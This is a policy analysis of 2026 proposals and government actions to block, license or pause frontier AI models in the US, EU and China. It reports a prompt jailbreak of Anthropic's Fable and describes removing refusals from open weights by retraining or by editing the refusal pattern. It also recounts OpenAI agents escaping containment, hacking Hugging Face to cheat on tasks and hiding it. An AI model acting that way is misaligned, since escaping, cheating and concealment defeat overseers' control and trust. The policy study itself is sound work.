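Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that does $20 billion in damage (the numbers are invented). Assume also that the model would attack critical infrastructure without meaningful human oversight, so that the attack counts under all the texts. The expected damage is $200 million a year.

Under an "unreasonable risk" test, a court would compare that figure with the cost of precautions. Suppose better screening of hacking requests would cost $30 million a year and cut the chance of an attack to 0.25%. Expected damage would fall by $150 million, to $50 million. Because that saving exceeds the cost of the screening, a developer that released the model without it would be taking an unreasonable risk, and either state ban should have stopped the release.

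The case is harder once the developer has installed the screening. If the only precaution left is to withhold the model, the court has to weigh $50 million of expected damage against the model's benefits. It might allow the release if the model brings users $2 billion a year in benefits they can't get elsewhere, and forbid it if an older, safer model does nearly the same work.

The original model, without the screening, meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion damage threshold because the attack would cause $20 billion in damage. The threshold depends on the size of a single incident, so a model certain to cause a $900 million loss every year does not meet it, even though its expected damage is four and a half times that of the original model.

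The risk must also be imminent, which in everyday English means about to happen. An attack with about a 0.25% chance of happening during the 90 days of a final order would not normally be described that way. On this reading, the model could stay on sale for ten years, over which the chance of at least one attack is nearly 10%. If ten companies each released such a model and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be nearly 10% every year, and the Secretary still could not suspend any of the models.

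The bill's definition allows a much broader reading. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the listed harms. Under this wording, the attack itself need not be near. A model on sale today with a 1% chance of enabling the attack arguably poses a present risk. If a court agreed, and considered 1% "material", the Secretary could suspend the model, and the word "imminent" would add very little. As written, the bill might cover almost no models or a great many. Congress could settle the matter by stating a probability and a period, such as a 1% chance within a year.

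The verifiers' test gives another answer. If the model's benefits were worth $5 billion a year, they would outweigh the risk of a $20 billion attack until the chance of one reached 25% a year. Few people would accept that risk, least of all those who would suffer the attack without sharing in the benefits.

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a separate House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deemed *capable* of causing catastrophic harm. The model in the illustration would probably qualify whether the chance of an attack was 1% or 0.001%. This test is much easier to apply because the department wouldn't have to estimate that chance, but it could also cover many strong hacking models whose safeguards work well.

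### Deciding without good measurements

Nobody could work out a figure like the illustration's 1% for a real model. Testers can find out whether a model breaks into a practice network, but the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack also depends on how many criminals try, how well their targets defend themselves and whether the developer's safeguards hold. Expected damage would be $20 million if the true chance were 0.1% and $1 billion if it were 5%, so by this calculation the $30 million screening system could be a waste of money or a bargain. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the framework behind its draft that evaluating and governing frontier AI is a young discipline.

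This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on a precise probability, but a weaker one to having a rule at all, because a government that allows every release is also making a judgement about risk. Poor measurement hurts whichever side has to prove its case. If developers have to show that they took reasonable steps, a developer that knows little about its model will struggle to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the government has to show an imminent danger, so a release is harder to block when little is known about the model.

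That allocation makes more sense when the company hosts the model itself, because officials can wait for better evidence and suspend the model later, at the risk of some harm in between. If the company plans to publish the weights, officials have to act before it does. Neither the FRONTIER Act's definition of imminent risk nor the reported terms of Anthropic's draft set a lower standard of proof for releases that can't be reversed.

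### When a company drafts the rule

Anthropic would have to obey the law it is proposing, so it has an obvious interest in a high threshold for intervention. In *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, Wilkins (2026) complains that the draft would give AI laboratories significant discretion. The company replies that the bill follows a framework it has advocated openly since June, and calls the policies sensible.

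The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are weak evidence of self-dealing, because California's law and the FRONTIER Act use the same ones. The word "imminent" matters more. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic asked Congress to create legal authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. According to Politico, the October draft would allow a block only if the risk was also imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same requirement, so Anthropic's wording is not unusual, but a company that expected to release risky models would benefit from it.

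The draft also lists fewer dangers. According to Politico, it covers biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, all of which are in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The blocking power would apparently not cover a model that gave expert help with nerve gas, however many people it endangered.

Both proposals let developers pay the verifiers who check them. King argues that competition will reward good verifiers, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, but developers may also prefer a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act's main protection against this is that Commerce can revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

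### Could officials abuse the power?

An official who can take a company's main product off the market could use that power to punish a critic or help a rival. The FRONTIER Act limits this risk by requiring written reasons for a final order, notice to Congress within three days of any order, and expiry dates. But courts can't review a provisional order while it is in force, except on constitutional grounds. An official acting in bad faith could therefore delay a release for up to 45 days before a judge examined the evidence.

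Anthropic's draft gives better protection here, because a judge would have to agree before the model came off the market. That would delay action in a real emergency. The delay could be short, since American judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours, but they would need evidence they could understand in that time. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model at once and require a judge's approval within a few days.

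Both proposals would also stop other federal officials from using different powers for the same purpose. This is a current concern because the government used export controls in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models offline. The FRONTIER Act's restriction applies even to the president, but it covers only actions based wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival, could argue that the restriction did not apply.

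## What has happened where governments already hold models back?

The US government held back models from two leading companies in June 2026, although Congress had passed none of the bills that would explicitly empower it to do so. The European Union already has such a power in law, and China makes public chatbots pass a security assessment before they launch. The American case is the most informative, because officials took a leading model away from people who were already using it.

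### From a voluntary framework to an order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework that works roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability.
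2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Tom's Hardware, Trump had abandoned a draft in May that allowed 90 days of access. The James Madison Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been offering models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing before release since 2024.

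The framework's tests cover only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also strong at hacking.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, while officials were still designing the framework. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

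Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, use either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

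The letter was an odd way to address the danger of hacking. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out a Canadian bank's security team. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

### What the order protected against

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

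If those results are right, the order denied attackers almost nothing, because they could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government offered no public evidence against it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the letter before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the episode and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

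The government's best defence is that it had to decide quickly. A technique that exposes one minor flaw might expose many more within days, and Anthropic described the model behind Fable's safeguards as better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also hosted the model itself, so a pause was easy to reverse. These are good arguments for a short pause while experts examined the report, but weaker ones for a shutdown that began without a written reason and lasted more than two weeks.

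The shutdown led to one measurable improvement. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company could probably have built the same classifier with Fable still online. Meanwhile, the people using Mythos to find and repair flaws had lost access to it, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted American allies' cyber capabilities.

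Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on four points:

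- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others can find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if weaker models offered the same help. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would score much higher, but testers had not found one for Fable by the end of June. Officials could use such a scale to justify intervening or to decide against it, but they would want to check it carefully first, because the companies it would restrain are writing it.

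### Access returns, and OpenAI waits

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. According to Quartz (2026), the exemption covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable in the letter.

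The government thus restored Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable. That order makes sense if the concern is who has access, because officials knew every recipient of Mythos but could not know every user of Fable.

The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research.

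OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day that Mythos partly returned, but only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

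The delay may have given those partners about twelve days to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same model. It is unclear whether they found any.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

American export law covers goods, software and technology, which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use them. The Commerce Department normally publishes rules on what needs a licence. It can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments,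 which review ordinary licence applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The second might justify cutting off users linked to those services, but it is a much weaker basis for cutting off every Canadian and Japanese user as well.

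Even if Commerce may control the models, a licence is needed only for an export. An export ordinarily means sending an item out of the country, but a *deemed export* happens inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague, the law treats the designs as having been exported to India.

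Giving a foreign employee a model's weights would probably count as a release. A customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, source code or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. A Commerce Department bureau wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

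For a customer abroad, the nearest comparison is ordinary software that runs on a company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of such software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to let the bureau regulate remote access. The proposal suggests that the bureau does not already have that authority.

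Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories use the answers for distillation, so the answers arguably transfer part of the technology. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares the answers to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

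Another possibility, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item. This avoids the argument about release, because someone clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

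Critics have the stronger argument under the existing rules, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane. Commerce could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer would have no precedent to rely on.

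### How voluntary is the framework?

Kessler was fairly open about this. When asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, he said that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignored the executive order, and that companies now knew it, S&P Global reported.

Commentators with different politics concluded that the framework amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as an involuntary preapproval regime labeled voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

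Calling the framework "licensing" overstates its legal force. A developer that skips it and releases a model has broken no rule, but risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. That letter formally demands a licence, but because it names particular models, it works like a power to block one product. For a company with millions of paying customers, that risk may differ little in practice from a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that officials could not lawfully impose a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. If companies comply without a legal challenge, however, the courts have no case to rule on.

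The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, so a start-up that has not seen it cannot prepare for it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether a developer may also share a model with foreign governments.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. In a longer analysis for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the published order would reveal it.

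### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon, whose researchers had set off the June order, did not sign. The main promises, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), are that each company will set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

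The controls concern what models do by themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a promise that AI tools will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", made in response to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. The promise would not obviously cover a criminal who deliberately uses a model to hack, which was the worry behind the June order.

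Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The accord leaves room for later laws based on the same steps.

After meeting the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They made a softer promise about the board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

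If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But Illinois specifies what its auditors must examine and publishes a summary of their findings. Under the accord as reported, a company could receive a damning audit, show it to its board and release the model anyway. The strongest restraint that week came from OpenAI acting alone, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

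### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission appears not to have used it by early December.

The surrounding articles describe how a case would normally proceed:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information. An independent scientific panel can prompt it to act by sending an alert about a specific risk.
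2. If the documents are not enough, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. It can demand access through the developer's servers or to the source code, and can appoint outside experts.
3. The AI Office may open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate precautions, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise the Commission can require precautions, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer that refuses.

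Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though it can skip this step in an emergency. They can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The article lets the Commission order precautions only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can order a model off the market if that is simply "necessary and appropriate". A cautious Commission will probably want at least as much evidence before removing a model, but the text leaves this to its judgement and to the courts.

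Under this procedure, the Amazon report would probably have led to questions first. Anthropic could have shown within days that weaker models found the same flaws, and Fable might never have gone offline. But if the jailbreak had been universal, ten working days would have been far too long, and the outcome would have depended on whether the Commission was willing to use the emergency exception.

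A European order would also be easier to obey because it would apply to the European market. A company can estimate a customer's location from billing records and internet addresses much more easily than it can establish their citizenship.

### China tests before release, mostly for content

China comes closest to true licensing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The company tests the service itself or hires someone else to test it, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model with their own questions before registering it. The measures do not apply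 to research or internal use.

A technical document from February 2024, on which a later national standard builds, sets the pass marks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

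The 31 risks fall into five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The first group includes inciting the overthrow of the state and promoting terrorism. A company cannot pass the third test with a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics or history.

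These tests mainly check the content of a model's answers. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. The listed tests would not show whether a model could break into a power company's network.

The pass marks suit political content better than weapons. A model that answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions still passes. The regulator can have answers that insult a national hero corrected later, but if even one of the 15 is a working recipe for nerve gas, a single user may be enough to cause a disaster.

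## What would be gained by controlling development as well as release?

China's security assessment does not apply to research or internal use, and the American framework covers the weeks before other companies receive a model. By then the developer may have been running the model for months. Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would apply earlier, some before training begins.

### The argument for acting before release

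The case rests on three premises:

1. A model can cause serious harm while only its developer has it.
2. A rule that takes effect at release does not apply during that time.
3. Nobody can undo some of this harm afterwards.

An unreleased model could cause harm in three ways. A spy could copy the weights and run the model without the filters the developer puts on its public version. An employee with access to an unfiltered version could use it to plan an attack. Or the model could do something harmful that nobody asked for.

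The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest public example of a model acting by itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents (copies of a model carrying out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted to major lapses.

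Existing rules do little to control AI systems before release. California, New York and Illinois require developers to summarize the risks of internal use, but developers do not need anyone's permission for it.

Supporters of early control add that a company can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the research group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If this feedback became strong enough, a company could develop several generations of models before releasing one. Researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement*.

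The premises are well supported, but they do not by themselves justify a ban on training, because better security would address theft and strict access rules would address misuse by staff. The case for forbidding a model depends on whether its developer can contain it. If it can, the law can let companies build dangerous models and instead regulate how they are used. The July break-in suggests that at least one leading company could not be sure of containing its own models.

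### What early control would cost

A release is public almost by definition, but development is harder to observe because it happens inside company buildings. Large training runs are still partly visible from outside because they need so many chips. An Nvidia H100 can realistically perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^25 operations would take 10,000 of them about a month. The electricity company would notice a site of that size, but it couldn't tell whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or running experiments designed by an existing model.

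Officials would therefore need access to the company's records and staff. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants greater visibility into internal use and a power to investigate serious incidents. Companies can also change their own checks without warning. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in one of its models. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post from the campaign group ControlAI, the Financial Times reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such dangers.

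A ban also prevents whatever good the forbidden models would have done. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the think tank ITIF, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The loss is serious because the same general ability makes a model useful both to a cancer researcher and to someone designing a pathogen. It is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a delay of a few months, after which society would still get most of the benefit.

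### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the strictest of the three proposals on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent prohibition with a pause followed by a licensing system.

The bill's prohibition covers *superintelligence*. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

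The pause would start immediately and cover work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a level that dozens of models had reached by mid-2025. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

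Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to the sponsors' summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti 2026: *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

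### Do current models already break the ban?

The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the ban on deployment includes internal use. It lists six such traits. Five are the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
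- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders' office listed among the dangerous abilities the bill would outlaw, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that today's leading models already have these traits, citing the sponsors' own press release, which said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

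The argument about research is weaker than it looks, because a court could read "automate" as requiring a model to do the whole job of AI research. American courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so a developer whose model writes code for human researchers would have a reasonable defence.

It would have no such defence on hacking or deception. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also attempted deception, and either trait is enough for the bill to apply. Schlangen is therefore right about the main point. Read literally, the bill would outlaw at least some models that companies already have. The ban on possession would apply even if those models stayed on the company's own servers.

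That outcome might suit people who think current models are too dangerous, but it fits badly with the rest of the bill, which sets up a department to license advanced AI after the pause. A company could hardly get a charter for a good programming model if any model that programs well can also hack. Under the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which partly addresses this problem. But it is difficult to remove hacking skill without damaging ordinary programming, and blocking hacking requests leaves the skill in the model.

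The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A developer that trained a larger model knowing it might turn out to be deceptive could risk prosecution before running any tests. Congress could fix much of this by defining each ability by a measured level of performance, such as success in a specified share of attacks on a well-defended practice network.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement and might attract Republicans. Its drafters would have to define that term, which the September bill uses once without defining. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, but President Trump could veto a ban.

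### The AI Threat Prevention Act

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a draft law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. The institute cites the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human control.

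The act is a draft and does not appear to be before Congress. The institute credits it to its own Hamza Chaudhry and names no congressional sponsor or bill number. As of early December, there was no sign that a member had introduced it.

A test required only before release would let a company use a new model in its own research before an outsider had examined it. Requiring the test before *use* would prevent this, if "use" includes internal use, as the wording suggests. Independent testing would also prevent a company from leaving out an alarming result.

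A model has to exist before anyone can test it, so someone could steal it before the tests. Testing can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise. A testing law would need rules on where the tests take place and how well the testers isolate the model. Otherwise a company could comply with the law and still cause the accident that the law was meant to prevent.

### Amodei's speed limit

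In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) sets out a third approach. He proposes that a federal law include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on how fast the frontier advances. He argues that a general pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely if they take enough care.

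The government could block risky training, which goes further than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. The embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's. This is a good way for outsiders to see development, provided that someone other than the company can decide what the evaluators look at.

The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Suppose that the first model takes 180 days to build and that each new model halves the time needed for the next. The table shows when each model would be finished if work on the next one stopped during the wait (the numbers are invented).

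| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| 2 | Day 270 | Day 284 | Day 330 |
| 3 | Day 315 | Day 343 | Day 435 |
| 4 | Day 338 | Day 380 | Day 518 |
| 5 | Day 349 | Day 405 | Day 589 |

A 60-day wait delays the second model by 60 days and the fifth by 240. It also stops the gaps between models from shrinking to almost nothing. The fifth model arrives 71 days after the fourth instead of 11, which gives evaluators time to do a good deal of work when they could otherwise have done very little. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

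How well the wait works depends largely on what counts as "much stronger". A company could make ten small improvements and argue that none of them triggered the wait. A law could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

The need to block training would be harder to prove than the need to block release, because officials would have to predict the dangers of a model that does not exist yet, presumably from tests on its predecessor and the developer's plans. They could almost never show imminent danger at that stage, as a standard like the one in the FRONTIER Act would require. The law would therefore need a lower standard, and officials would wrongly block more models as a result.

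Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic probably chose 14 days rather than the proposed 60 to 90 because a company that waited three months alone could lose its lead. Other companies may see the plan as self-interested. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

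### One country's ban

Congress can stop training runs in the United States but not in China. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* gives this as a reason to reject a moratorium, arguing that China is not slowing down.

An American ban would still gain some time, because American companies lead. Epoch AI found that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months. If that gap is a fair guide, foreign developers that kept up their pace would reach today's American level in about half a year. They might take longer without new American models to distil. Export controls on chips, which the Sanders-Casar bill would make part of US policy, could slow them further. Once they caught up, the ban would restrain only the countries that had adopted it.

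Some industry leaders have said they would accept a slowdown if others joined. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Verifying this would be hard, since a secret training run is far easier to deny than a released model. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill would prohibit superintelligence too. Trump, however, told the United Nations in September that he opposes any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

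### What Paris and Manchester would add

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

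The alerts are the most useful part for unreleased models. If a model escaped from a laboratory in California, a quick warning could let companies in France look for it on their own systems. The commitment to testing is weaker because the words "where appropriate" let a signatory decide that a particular model needs no outside test.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

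The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could cover the two countries that matter most. Independent checks, if they extended to training, would also help with the problem Hassabis raised. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States or China could insist on wording as loose as "where appropriate", or refuse to let inspectors see unreleased models.

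## Can release rules reach open-weight, foreign and unreleased models?

Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026, five days before the Paris Call, which China did not sign. No American statute gave officials clear power to stop the release, and nobody can take the files back.

### Why a rule has to act before publication

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse some requests and run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. People who download the weights don't get the filters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that they can also get past the trained refusals through further training or jailbreaking. One method is to retrain the model on examples in which it answers forbidden requests. Another is to find the internal pattern that appears when the model is about to refuse and edit the weights to suppress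 it. Both cost very little compared with the original training.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, hardly needed such treatment. British and American government testers examined it in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated company network.

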